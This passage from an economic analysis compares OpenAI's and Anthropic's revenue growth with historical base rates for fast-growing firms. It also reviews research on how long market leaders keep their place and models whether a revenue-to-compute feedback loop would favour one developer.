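| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 points |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 points |
| Software | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 points |

Software firms grew more slowly on average, but their growth varied more. If growth followed normal curves with these averages and standard deviations, a software firm would be more than twenty times as likely as a typical firm to grow 50% a year for five years. Normal curves are unreliable this far from the average, so only the direction of the difference is informative. Looking only at software firms also shrinks the sample to 350 overlapping periods, so the absence of a 108% case is weak evidence against such growth.

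Growth rates also varied more in some decades than in others. Real growth had a standard deviation of 5.4 points among periods that began in the 1950s and 12.6 points among those that began in the 1990s, when the commercial internet spread. About half of the 25 fastest periods fell in the 1990s. If the AI boom resembles the 1990s more than the 1950s, fast growth is more likely than the pooled figures imply, although much of the fast growth of the 1990s came from mergers.

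Mauboussin and Callahan give three reasons why the past may be a poor guide to OpenAI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and 28 for Instagram, though many users pay nothing. OpenAI's sales grew by about 255% in 2025. And firms that invest mainly in software, research and other intangible assets tend to grow faster and at more varied rates.

However, the sample already includes earlier technologies used across the whole economy, such as the integrated circuit. OpenAI also depends on data centres, and large construction projects usually finish late or over budget. In a database of 16,000 projects collected by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. If a developer lacks the computing power to serve waiting customers, it cannot earn revenue from them.

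#### Selection

Analysts compare OpenAI with past firms because it has already grown unusually fast. Its revenue grew by 270% in 2024 and 255% in 2025, whereas most firms with $3.7 billion of sales are mature and grow by a few percent a year.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to include this information. The count of companies gives estimated odds of 1 to 2,230 that a firm will average 108% growth a year for five years. Suppose that half of the firms that manage this grow by 250% or more in the first year, and that one in a thousand other firms does. Growth that fast is then 500 times as likely for firms that manage the five-year average, so the odds for a firm that grew 255% in its first year become 500 to 2,230, a probability of about 18%. If one in a hundred other firms grows that fast in the first year, the probability is only about 2%.

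The inputs in that calculation are invented, but the calculation shows which number matters most. Mauboussin and Callahan report that other companies have grown by 255% or more in a year, mostly by making an acquisition or recovering from a slump. If we exclude those cases, OpenAI's 2025 growth is much stronger evidence.

Selection also makes fast-growing firms' prospects look better than they are, because the fastest growers in any group have usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose that start-ups' expected log growth varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, while luck in any one year has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or about 26%, of a firm's lead in log growth would carry over to the next year. A firm whose growth factor was 3.3 times the average firm's one year would be expected to have a growth factor only about 1.4 times the average the next.

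OpenAI's odds are therefore much better than those of a random firm its size, but much worse than extrapolating its recent growth would suggest. The best reference class would be all firms that had just grown this fast at this size, whether or not they kept growing.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 Epoch AI published a study that comes closer to that class. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, Epoch found only seven US companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. Even the later date would mean taking about half as long as Tesla and Meta did.

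Epoch also found that many companies that reached $10 billion quickly have never passed $40 billion, including Moderna, which makes vaccines, and Cheniere Energy, which exports liquefied natural gas. A list of only the firms that reached $100 billion would leave out these failures.

The table gives rounded figures from the companies' annual accounts, in billions of dollars. Nvidia's and Zoom's financial years end in January.

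| Firm | Fast growth | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.4 in 2002 to 6 in 2005 | 9% growth in 2009, then 111 by 2017 |
| Meta | 0.8 in 2009 to 118 in 2021 | A fall of about 1% in 2022, then growth again |
| Tesla | 12 in 2017 to 97 in 2023 | About 1% growth in 2024 |
| Nvidia | 27 in the year to January 2023 to 130 in the year to January 2025 | Growth resumed after a flat year |
| Moderna | 0.8 in 2020 to 18 in 2021 | 19 in 2022, 7 in 2023, 3 in 2024 |
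| Cheniere | 0.3 in 2015 to 33 in 2022 | 20 in 2023, 16 in 2024 |
| Zoom | 0.6 in the year to January 2020 to 4.1 in the year to January 2022 | 4.4, 4.5 and 4.7 in the next three years |

Moderna lost most of its sales because demand for its Covid-19 vaccine collapsed after the pandemic. Demand for AI as a whole is unlikely to collapse like this, but demand for one use of it could fall quickly if, for example, firms finish a one-off job such as converting old software. Cheniere's revenue depends heavily on the price of gas, which soared in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine and then fell. AI prices can fall too, and a developer's revenue would then shrink unless usage rose enough to make up for the lower prices.

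Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* describes the video-call company Zoom as the previous benchmark for sudden growth, with revenue up about fourfold. Zoom kept the customers it won during the pandemic but stopped finding many new ones. Such a plateau is easy to miss at the time because revenue never falls. It can do as much damage as a drop to a developer that has ordered computing power expecting further growth.

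Growth at Google, Meta and Tesla slowed gradually over many years. You and Bye describe the same path for AI, with growth falling from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and finally to the 20% to 30% a year of mature technology firms. They note that growth often follows a series of S-curves, each of which flattens as a new product reaches most of its potential customers, and that nobody knows how many more there will be.

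Nvidia, which makes the chips that train AI models, is the clearest example of a new S-curve in a large company. Its revenue stayed at about $27 billion for a year and then grew 4.8-fold in two years. Overall, it grew from $11 billion in the year ending January 2020 to $130 billion in the year ending January 2025, or 64% a year. OpenAI's forecast of 73% a year from a similar size is slightly faster. However, Nvidia is not an independent precedent, because AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them bought many of its chips.

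Axios searched informally for any company, in any industry or era, that had grown as fast as Anthropic at its size without acquisitions, and found none. It named OpenAI as the closest comparison, and Google's roughly 15-fold rise from 2002 to 2005 as the previous record for growth without acquisitions. In dollars, Anthropic added nearly four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as Google did in those three years. Dollar comparisons favour larger firms, but Anthropic also grew faster proportionally, with log growth of about 1.2 that quarter compared with about 0.23 a quarter for Google.

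### Are record times getting shorter?

*OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, takes a more optimistic view of the historical record. It lists how long firms took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue and finds that the time has shrunk by roughly 40% per decade.

| Firm | Reached $1 billion | Years to reach $100 billion | Implied growth per year |
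|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 28 | 18% |
| Amazon | 1997 | 18 | 29% |
| Google | 2003 | 14 | 39% |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2009 | 11 | 52% |
| ByteDance | 2017 | 6 | 115% |
| OpenAI (projected) | 2023 | 4 | 216% |

ByteDance shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Its implied growth of 115% a year for six years is faster than the 108% a year that OpenAI forecast for five. But it started from $1 billion, below the smallest size class that Mauboussin and Callahan tested. It is also a private Chinese company, so a sample of US public companies could not include it.

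The shortening trend is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm that reached $1 billion in 2017 can appear on a list compiled in 2025 only if it took eight years or less, while a firm that reached it in 1990 had 35 years. The five completed cases each took between 64% and 80% of the time available. Times on such a list would fall even if firms grew no faster than before, because the slower firms of recent generations have not finished yet. The trend is real only if each firm on the list was the fastest of its generation.

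Anthropic's growth supports the optimistic view better than OpenAI's does. Growth of another 23% from its run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 would bring it to $100 billion about two years after it passed $1 billion. Annual revenue takes longer to reach each threshold than a run rate does, but if Anthropic's revenue is about $53 billion in 2026, growth of 89% in 2027 would still bring it to $100 billion two years after its first year above $1 billion. No firm in Epoch's study or on FutureSearch's list went from $1 billion to $100 billion nearly that fast.

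### How the forecasts turned out

In May 2025, FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI's run rate would be $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance that it would be between $11 billion and $70 billion. This forecast was far more cautious than FutureSearch's table of record times. Sacra's profile *OpenAI* puts the run rate at $40 billion in July 2026, about a year earlier than forecast. FutureSearch has since replaced the forecast.

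Epoch AI found that OpenAI's growth had slowed abruptly at the end of 2023, from about 14-fold a year to 3.2-fold, and extended the slower trend to predict a run rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025. The prediction was almost exactly right. Anthropic's "base case" for 2025 was $2 billion of revenue, but by the middle of that year Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, expected the company to beat it easily.

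| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025 (company) | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic revenue of $2 billion in 2025 (company) | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI run rate above $20 billion at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI run rate of $39 billion in mid-2027 (FutureSearch) | $40 billion in July 2026 |
| OpenAI growth of 2.2-fold in 2026 (company budget) | About 2.7-fold |
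| OpenAI run rate of about $62 billion in November 2026 (company target) | $50 billion |

The 2.7-fold figure is an estimate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months to $22.4 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue matches an annual run rate of $50 billion, revenue for the year will be about $35 billion.

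Every forecast in the table from 2025 was too low or about right, but the most recent target was too high. In early November The Straits Times described OpenAI as having regained momentum, thanks to new models and price cuts. Less than a month later, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and was 20% below the company's hopes. The report's sources blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI pointed to its growing advertising business and new opportunities in cybersecurity. The two flat months could be the start of a plateau like Zoom's or only a pause like Nvidia's, and it is not yet possible to tell which from revenue figures alone.

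It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its long-range forecasts. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). From $35 billion, that would take growth of about 2.9-fold in 2027, faster than in 2026. The forecast of $145 billion for 2029 is much less demanding than it was, since revenue now needs to grow 61% a year for three years. The raised forecasts require growth of 74% a year to reach $184 billion in 2029, or 69% a year to reach $284 billion in 2030.

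If OpenAI followed the path of maturing firms that You and Bye describe, with revenue doubling in 2027, growing 50% in 2028 and growing 25% in 2029, its 2029 revenue would be about $131 billion. That is close to the original forecast, which looked almost impossible given the base rates, and well below the raised forecast.

Even if their growth stopped completely, both developers would have historically unusual records. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $35 billion until 2029, it would still have grown an average of 57% a year since 2024, a rate that about one period in a thousand reached in Mauboussin and Callahan's sample. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, which falls in their smallest size class. If its revenue stayed at about $53 billion until 2030, it would have grown an average of 63% a year since 2025. To average 108% a year over those five years, which no company in the sample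 achieved, it would need to grow only 35% a year from 2027 to 2030.

The base rates correctly showed that such growth is very rare, but they were a poor guide to whether these two firms would achieve it. They are more useful for predicting growth in the years ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are now much larger than the firms in the $2 billion to $5 billion class, and no US public company that started with $6.5 billion or more has grown even 73% a year for five years.

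### Growth is not market share

These records cover each firm's own sales but not its competitors'. Suppose OpenAI meets its forecast of $284 billion in 2030, which would be one of the fastest expansions in corporate history. The generative AI market was worth nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026, and OpenAI's current run rate is about a quarter of that. If the market doubles to $400 billion by 2030, OpenAI would hold 71% of it. If the market grows tenfold to $2 trillion, OpenAI would hold 14%, less than it does now.

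A firm's recorded growth can also come from buying another firm, without any new sales in the industry. AOL's 103% growth came mostly from absorbing Time Warner, which added to AOL's sales but not to the two companies' combined total. Standard Oil, which Axios includes in its comparison, took 34 years to gain near-monopoly control of American oil by buying competitors and securing secret rebates from railroads.

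## How long do market leaders usually stay in front?

Sacks's premise that technology markets consolidate is about how much of a market the largest firms hold. Lasting dominance also requires low *turnover*, meaning that the same firms stay at the top.

### Concentration without lasting leaders

Concentration can rise even while the leaders keep changing, as in these market shares of four made-up firms at five-year intervals.

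| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Two-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 35% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2,650 |
| Year 5 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 3,000 |
| Year 10 | 10% | 10% | 45% | 35% | 80% | 3,450 |

Concentration rises on both measures, but turnover does not fall. A different firm leads at each date, one of the top two loses its place in each five-year period, and by year 10 neither A nor B is in the top two.

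In *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, Davies and Geroski studied more than 200 leading British firms between 1979 and 1986. They found that concentration was usually fairly stable even though individual firms' market shares changed a great deal.

Over a longer period, the largest American firms have clearly increased their share of corporate assets. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses digitised tax statistics for 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards, so consolidation is not new or limited to technology.

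These are shares of the whole economy, though, and concentration in a particular market can move in the opposite direction. If the largest supermarket chain starts selling medicines and the largest pharmacy chain starts selling groceries, both firms can grow relative to the economy while shoppers gain another large seller of each product. The tax tables also leave out firms' names, so they can't show whether the same companies remained the largest.

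*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) follows named companies, tracing the origins of the firms on Fortune's lists of the largest American companies. Of the 500 largest industrial firms in 1955, 21% were still on the list of the 1,000 largest companies in 2018, and another 21% survived inside firms that had bought them. If only the independent survivors are counted, an average of about 2.4% of the remaining firms dropped out each year, or 22% per decade, but staying on such a long list is much easier than staying first in a market.

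Turnover among individual firms was high, but one generation of firms remained dominant. Companies founded between about 1880 and 1920 were the most common among the largest industrial firms in 1917, 1955 and 2018, so the median age of the largest firms rose from around 30 to 60 and then to 100. Of the 137 industrial companies from that generation on the 2018 list, only 50 had been among the 388 largest in 1955, and the other 87 reached the top later.

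Ma and colleagues attribute this pattern to a technology that made large-scale production worthwhile, combined with firms learning gradually from experience. They found no such generation of firms in American retail or British industry. If AI follows the American industrial pattern, companies founded in its early years could dominate for a century, but those companies would not necessarily be Anthropic and OpenAI.

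### How often the runner-up passes the leader

Judging whether twenty years is a long time for a typical leader to stay in front requires a benchmark. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, uses one based on pure chance, in which the gap between the leader's market share and the runner-up's is as likely to widen as to narrow, whatever its size. Under this rule, leads can last surprisingly long even between equally capable firms, for the same reason that Gibrat's law can produce a large firm by luck.

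The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that leaders last because they build up superior capabilities, which would make leads longer than the benchmark. The economist Joseph Schumpeter emphasised innovators that overthrow established firms, which would make leads shorter. Sutton compared the benchmark with 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to photocopiers, between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the test because mergers were rare there, and only one merger involved leading firms in these industries.

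The 2004 working paper behind the article counts the industries in which the runner-up passed the leader. The table measures time from the fifth year of the data.

| Years since the start | Industries where the runner-up had passed the leader | Expected from chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

In 35 of the 45 industries, or 78%, the runner-up did not pass the leader within ten years. No new entrant overtook a leader in any industry during the whole period.

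After the first few years, the market leader changed less often than expected by chance, but the numbers in the table are within the expected range. Sutton repeated the count from four starting dates, and the result fell outside the range for two of them.

He also tried a test that does not depend on how volatile an industry is. He divided the years after two firms' shares crossed into two halves. If the gap moves at random, the chance of another crossing in the second half is exactly one in two. Eighteen industries had a crossing early enough for this test, so about nine should have had another in the second half. Only five did, and chance would produce five or fewer 4.8% of the time. This suggests that firms that get ahead tend to stay ahead somewhat longer than they would by luck alone.

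A leader's size gives it some protection. Sutton found that the variance of yearly changes in market share is proportional to the share itself, so a firm with 40% of a market typically has changes twice as large, in percentage points, as a firm with 10%, but half as large relative to its own share. The steadying effect of size is weaker in data on whole companies, where a firm four times as large as another is about three-quarters as volatile.

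In the four most concentrated industries, when one of the top two firms gained market share, the other usually lost it. The runner-up never passed the leader, but the leaders started far ahead and market shares barely moved. Anthropic and OpenAI together take a similarly large share of AI start-ups' revenue, but the gap between them is small and changes quickly, so those four industries are weak evidence that whichever is ahead will stay there.

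#### Differences between industries

Individual industries can differ greatly from the average. As Japanese cash registers went from electromagnetic to electronic machines and then to computer networks, the technical advantage passed from one firm to another. Margarine makers constantly launched new products, but rivals immediately copied every success and market shares hardly changed. In beer, Asahi was the fourth-largest firm until it launched a "dry" beer in the 1980s. Its rivals responded slowly, and Asahi rose to second place.

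In pocket calculators, the top two firms spent heavily on innovation and gained share together at the expense of all smaller firms. This case comes closest to what people expect of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Sutton doubts that anyone could have predicted the result from the industry's observable features in 1974, because photocopiers and colour film also had rapid innovation and developed differently. He therefore treats the longer leads in his data as an average of many industry-specific causes, so the pattern might not hold in another sample.

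Kato and Honjo (2007), in *The persistence of market leadership*, also studied Japanese manufacturing and found that leaders kept their position for 20 years on average from 1975. Leads tended to last in industries that needed a lot of capital, and were less likely to last in those with heavy research spending or unstable demand. AI development needs huge amounts of capital, which suggests that leads will last, but its heavy research spending and unstable demand suggest the opposite.

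The record for brands is longer. The marketing researchers Golder, Irwin and Mitra identified the leading brand in 125 product categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. According to ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership*, a summary of their study, it took between 12 and 52 years for half of the leaders to lose first place, depending on the era and the type of product. Leads were shorter in recent eras, and brands that lost first place very rarely regained it. If that held for AI developers, OpenAI would be unlikely to regain the lead, although its revenue is still close enough to Anthropic's that the order could easily change.

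### Leading American firms have become harder to displace

*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measures the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms by sales has left the top four after four years. This chance rose for several decades from 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000, as the same team reported in *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (2020). The business newsletter EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying that it had dropped from over 20% to around 10%.

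In banking, concentration has risen while turnover among the largest banks has fallen. In *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (2023), Bessen reports that the four-year displacement rate for the top four banks fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. Their combined market share rose from 14% in 1997 to 20%.

Bessen and colleagues looked at several possible causes of the fall in displacement, including acquisitions, lobbying and economies of scale. The gap between the top firms and the next tier on these measures had not changed when displacement fell, but spending on *proprietary software*, which firms develop for their own use, had. Walmart's inventory systems, for example, let it manage more than 100,000 items per store. The researchers estimate that such investments account for most of the decline and that the link appears to be causal.

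This explanation may not apply to AI developers. It concerns software that a firm keeps to itself, whereas anyone, including a customer's competitors, can buy access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Bessen also found that, after 2000, productive firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s, so smaller ones had less chance of catching up with the leaders. AI start-ups are an obvious exception.

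*Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2022) found a similar trend among listed American companies. In the late 1990s, about 15% of industries had a new sales leader each year, and the figure has since fallen to about 9%. The average leader's share of industry sales rose from about 40% in the 1990s to over 50% in 2017.

She instead points to smaller firms' patents, which became much less valuable after 2000 relative to the patents those firms already had, judging by the stock market's reaction to each one. During the 1990s these firms had made unusually large improvements, which she links to the spread of computers and the internet. Once the new technology was widespread, challengers had fewer chances to overtake the leader. If this is right, displacement should be more common while a technology is new, and today's low American displacement rates would understate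 the risk to AI leaders.

The decline may also be mostly American. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, an OECD working paper on 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, reports that leaders' positions remained about equally contestable, though there were some signs of declining dynamism.

### From hundreds of car makers to three

Most of these studies cover established industries. New industries often go through a *shakeout*, in which the number of producers falls sharply while output keeps growing. The economist Steven Klepper attributed shakeouts to the returns to research on production methods.

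If a better method costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 per car, a firm that makes 500,000 cars a year saves $5 million in the first year. A firm that makes 20,000 saves only $200,000, so it has little reason to develop the method. The large firm's costs fall, it expands, and the price of cars drops. Small firms then lose money and leave. New firms usually start small, so entry nearly stops too. The survivors tend to be firms that were good at research and entered early, which gave them the most time to grow.

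American car making followed this pattern. The number of producers fell from roughly 270 in 1909 to nine by 1941, even though people were buying far more cars. Ford, founded in 1903, introduced the moving assembly line in 1913 and cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. The three companies that came to dominate all grew out of firms from the industry's first years.

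Their order changed completely, however. The shares below are approximate.

| | Ford | General Motors | Chrysler | Two-firm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 56% | 13% | – | about 69% |
| 1937 | 21% | 42% | 25% | about 67% |

The two-firm share barely changed in sixteen years, but Ford fell from first place to third. Chrysler, which took over an older car maker in 1925, went from nothing to second. Ford had relied on one cheap model, while General Motors offered a range of cars at different prices and updated them regularly. In 1921 an observer could have argued from Ford's scale, costs and market share that its lead was permanent.

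General Motors outsold every rival in the United States from 1931 until Toyota passed it in 2021. A shakeout can therefore end in decades of stable leadership, but the lasting leader may not be the firm that was ahead halfway through.

### Search engines and browsers

AltaVista was the leading search engine of the mid-1990s. It launched in December 1995 and handled about 300,000 searches in its first day, according to *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026). Google, founded in 1998, gave better results by ranking pages according to the links that pointed to them. Users could switch just by typing a different address, and within a few years Google was ahead. It still handles the large majority of searches.

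Netscape released its web browser in December 1994, and by 1996 most people on the web used it. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in 1995, gave it away and built it into Windows, the operating system on most personal computers. Internet Explorer overtook Netscape around the end of 1998 and had more than 90% of the market by the early 2000s. American courts later found that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its Windows monopoly. Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in 2012.

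| | Early leader | Firm that displaced it | Main reason | How long the new lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | AltaVista | Google | A better product and easy switching | More than 20 years so far |
| Browsers | Netscape | Microsoft | Control of the operating system | About 14 years |

Sacks would be right that both markets consolidated, but neither consolidated around its early leader. An AI developer could lose its lead in either way, because a business that rents a model can often switch to a better one, and Alphabet and Microsoft control software through which many people first encounter AI.

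Roytburg describes fears in April 2026 of an "AltaVista moment" for OpenAI, after a report that it had missed revenue goals while Claude and Gemini took market share. OpenAI's run rate then doubled by early October. AltaVista's business did not double during its fall, so the analogy was at least premature.

#### Why famous cases prove little

Examples chosen for their outcomes don't show how common those outcomes are. People remember AltaVista and Netscape because they lost their lead, but someone arguing that leaders last could pick General Motors or Google, which has led search for two decades.

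Even if the two markets had been a random sample, two displacements out of two would be weak evidence. A true displacement rate of 22% would produce that result about 5% of the time, since 0.22² ≈ 0.05. Two cases are too few to distinguish a rate of 22% from one of 90% with much confidence, and those rates have very different implications for Anthropic.

Broader counts suggest that it is unusual for a small newcomer to defeat a giant with a cheap and initially inferior technology. A Foresight for Development summary of research on disruption reports that entrants attacking from below accounted for only 8% of technology disruptions and 25% of firm disruptions. Established firms were significantly more likely than entrants to cause disruption. This makes Alphabet a more likely threat to the two AI leaders than an unknown start-up is.

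### Where AI development stands

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the market for general-purpose AI models is about four years old. The browser market was about that old when Microsoft overtook Netscape. Four years after AltaVista's launch, Google was a young company with a small share of searches. The car industry was more than thirty years old when General Motors took a lasting lead.

Some features of AI development resemble a shakeout. Training a frontier model has become so expensive that few companies can attempt it, revenue is concentrated in two firms, and xAI now rents out data centres to a rival.

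Other features are typical of an earlier stage. Businesses began to spend heavily on coding agents only around the end of 2025, a different company took first place a few months later, and Z.ai has grown faster than either leader. The technology analyst Gene Munster, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, told Roytburg that the conversation about AI could be totally different in two years.

The closest parallel in car making is probably the period from 1909 to the mid-1920s, when the number of producers was already falling but their eventual ranking was not settled. The comparison is loose because a car maker that fell behind needed years to design a new car and equip a factory, while AI developers release new models every few months.

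### The odds for today's top two

We can use each study to roughly estimate a leader's chance of keeping its place for ten years, if we assume that the risk of losing it is the same every year. *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* (Van Esbroeck, 2025) offers some support for this assumption, finding that large firms had a similar chance of staying at the top whatever their rank, with a slight advantage for those that had been there longest.

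| Evidence | What has to stay the same | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese industries (Sutton) | The runner-up never passes the leader | 78% |
| Japanese industries (Kato and Honjo) | The leader keeps first place | about 61% |
| Consumer brands (ARF) | The brand keeps first place | 56–88% |
| US industries, late 1990s rate (Olmstead-Rumsey) | No new leader in any of the ten years | 20% |
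| US industries, recent rate (Olmstead-Rumsey) | No new leader in any of the ten years | 39% |
| US top four, rate before the decline (Bessen) | The firm is never displaced from the top four | 57% |
| US top four, recent rate (Bessen) | The firm is never displaced from the top four | 77% |

To get the last two rows, we raise the chance of surviving four years to the power 2.5, which gives 0.9^2.5 ≈ 0.77 for the recent rate. Olmstead-Rumsey's rates give the lowest chances partly because her measure is the strictest. A leader that loses first place for one year and then regains it counts as displaced, and one that leaves the stock market also disappears from her data.

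If Anthropic and OpenAI, today's top two, face independent risks of displacement, Bessen's rates imply a 33% to 59% chance (0.57² to 0.77²) that both stay in the top four. The chance that both stay in the top two is lower. But some markets are more stable than others, which would make the two firms' chances positively correlated and raise the probability that both stay.

AI revenue is also more volatile than the sales of most large companies, as Anthropic's rapid gains on OpenAI have shown. A reasonable starting estimate is a 25% to 50% chance that the same two firms hold the top two places in ten years, in either order, and perhaps a 40% to 60% chance that Anthropic is first. The upper ends of these ranges already assume that the AI industry settles down as car making did.

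These estimates assume that Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two now. If Alphabet's unreported Gemini revenue is already as large as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have to win a place in the top two, and challengers are less likely to enter the top two than leaders are to stay there.

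## Does AI development give the leader a growing advantage?

The ten-year odds for today's leaders are based on industries such as beer, banking and cars. People who think AI will be different usually describe a loop in which revenue pays for computing power ("compute"), compute produces better models, and better models bring in more revenue. If the loop is strong, being ahead makes a firm grow faster, and the record of other industries understates its chances of staying ahead.

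### The loop from revenue to compute and back

Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls this loop a flywheel and cites OpenAI's own figures as evidence. The company's revenue run rate was about $10 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity in each year from 2023 to 2025, while revenue and capacity each grew about tenfold. She believes that more compute would have brought in customers sooner. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), she adds another link to the loop, in which OpenAI improves its models by learning from how people use its products.

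A constant ratio would also appear if OpenAI ordered enough compute for the sales it expected, in which case demand would be driving compute. Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use and sometimes behind it, and three pairs of rising numbers can't show which usually comes first.

Anthropic's revenue has followed compute much less closely. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica 2026) reports that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *AI* (Parekh 2026) reports that revenue in that quarter was 14.7 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. In log terms, growth in compute spending accounts for about half of the revenue growth (1.39 of 2.69). The other half came from earning more per dollar of compute, which a firm can do by charging more, giving customers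 a larger share of its chips or running its models more efficiently.

This second source of growth stopped in the third quarter. If compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, as Sacra estimates, Anthropic earned about $1.71 in revenue for each dollar it spent on them. Its compute spending rose by nearly 80% while revenue rose by 47%, partly because it bought compute on short contracts, which Nolan reports cost it significantly more than its multi-year deals.

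Investors also weaken the link between being ahead and having compute, because they will finance a firm that is behind if they like its prospects. They financed Anthropic when OpenAI had thirteen times its revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, by Parekh's account, while it raised $110.8 billion in new financing.

### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows what the loop would do to two firms. Let r be the log ratio of firm A's revenue to firm B's, and let b measure how strongly a lead affects growth:

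A's log growth = g + b × r

B's log growth = g − b × r

The shared growth g cancels, so the log ratio changes at a rate of 2b times itself, and after T years

r(T) = r(0) × e^(2bT)

If b is positive, any lead widens at an increasing pace. If b is zero, size has no effect on growth and Gibrat's law holds. If b is negative, the firms converge.

If revenues are again 81 and 70, r(0) is 0.146. With b at 0.25 a year, the log ratio after five years is 0.146 × e^2.5, or 1.78, and A's share of the pair's revenue has risen from 54% to about 86%.

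This calculation leaves out luck. The next table shows the position after five years when each firm's growth also includes a random yearly shock with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier random-growth example.

| b | A's share without luck | A still leads | Either firm has at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 50% | 51% | 5% |
| 0 | 54% | 54% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 56% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 58% | 87% |

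A strong feedback loop would make it very likely that one firm will dominate, but it would hardly help predict whether that firm will be Anthropic. The loop amplifies a lucky first year as readily as an existing lead, and A's lead of 81 to 70 is small compared with the effect of one year's luck. Even after fifty years, A would have only about a 58% chance of being the larger firm, or 75% if B's revenue were 50, OpenAI's net run rate.

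The model is limited because it lets the gap grow without end and leaves out every other firm. It also assumes that a lead in revenue drives the loop, which might instead depend on a lead in model quality or chips.

### What the revenue record implies about b

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was about twenty times Anthropic's. If b had been 0.25, that multiple would have grown to about 140 within a year, but it fell to less than seven. With shocks of 0.5, a reversal that large would happen by chance about once in 1,800 tries.

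A negative b does not explain the record either, because convergence closes a gap but never reverses it, and Anthropic went on to take the lead. The log ratio rose by similar amounts in 2024, 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, which looks more like a steady advantage unrelated to relative size. Better coding products are one possible source.

We can allow for such an advantage by adding a constant d to the yearly change in the log ratio:

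yearly change in r = d + 2b × r

Fitting this line to the three steps gives a b of about +0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.7. That range is consistent with rapid convergence, Gibrat's law, or a feedback loop that would produce a monopoly in a few years.

Since Anthropic took the lead, the ratio has shown no trend. It was 0.49 at the end of July 2026 and about 0.48 three months later, if OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion. Over three months, a b of 0.25 would have raised the ratio from 0.49 to only 0.56, while ordinary shocks would typically move it by 0.35 in either direction. A few months of data on two firms can't establish the sign of b, and a few years of data probably can't either.

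Compute gives a slightly better test of the loop. OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025 but lost first place within about four months, which is evidence against a strong version of the loop.

### Costs that rise with the market

The loop is a claim about which firm wins. An older theory, from John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explains why very few firms might share the market, whichever firms they are. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market.

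In a standard model of competition, N equal firms sharing a market with total revenue S each earn S/N² before fixed costs. If entering costs a fixed amount F, firms keep entering until S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F) and the market becomes less concentrated as it grows. With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $100 billion market has room for 10 firms and a $10 trillion market has room for 100.

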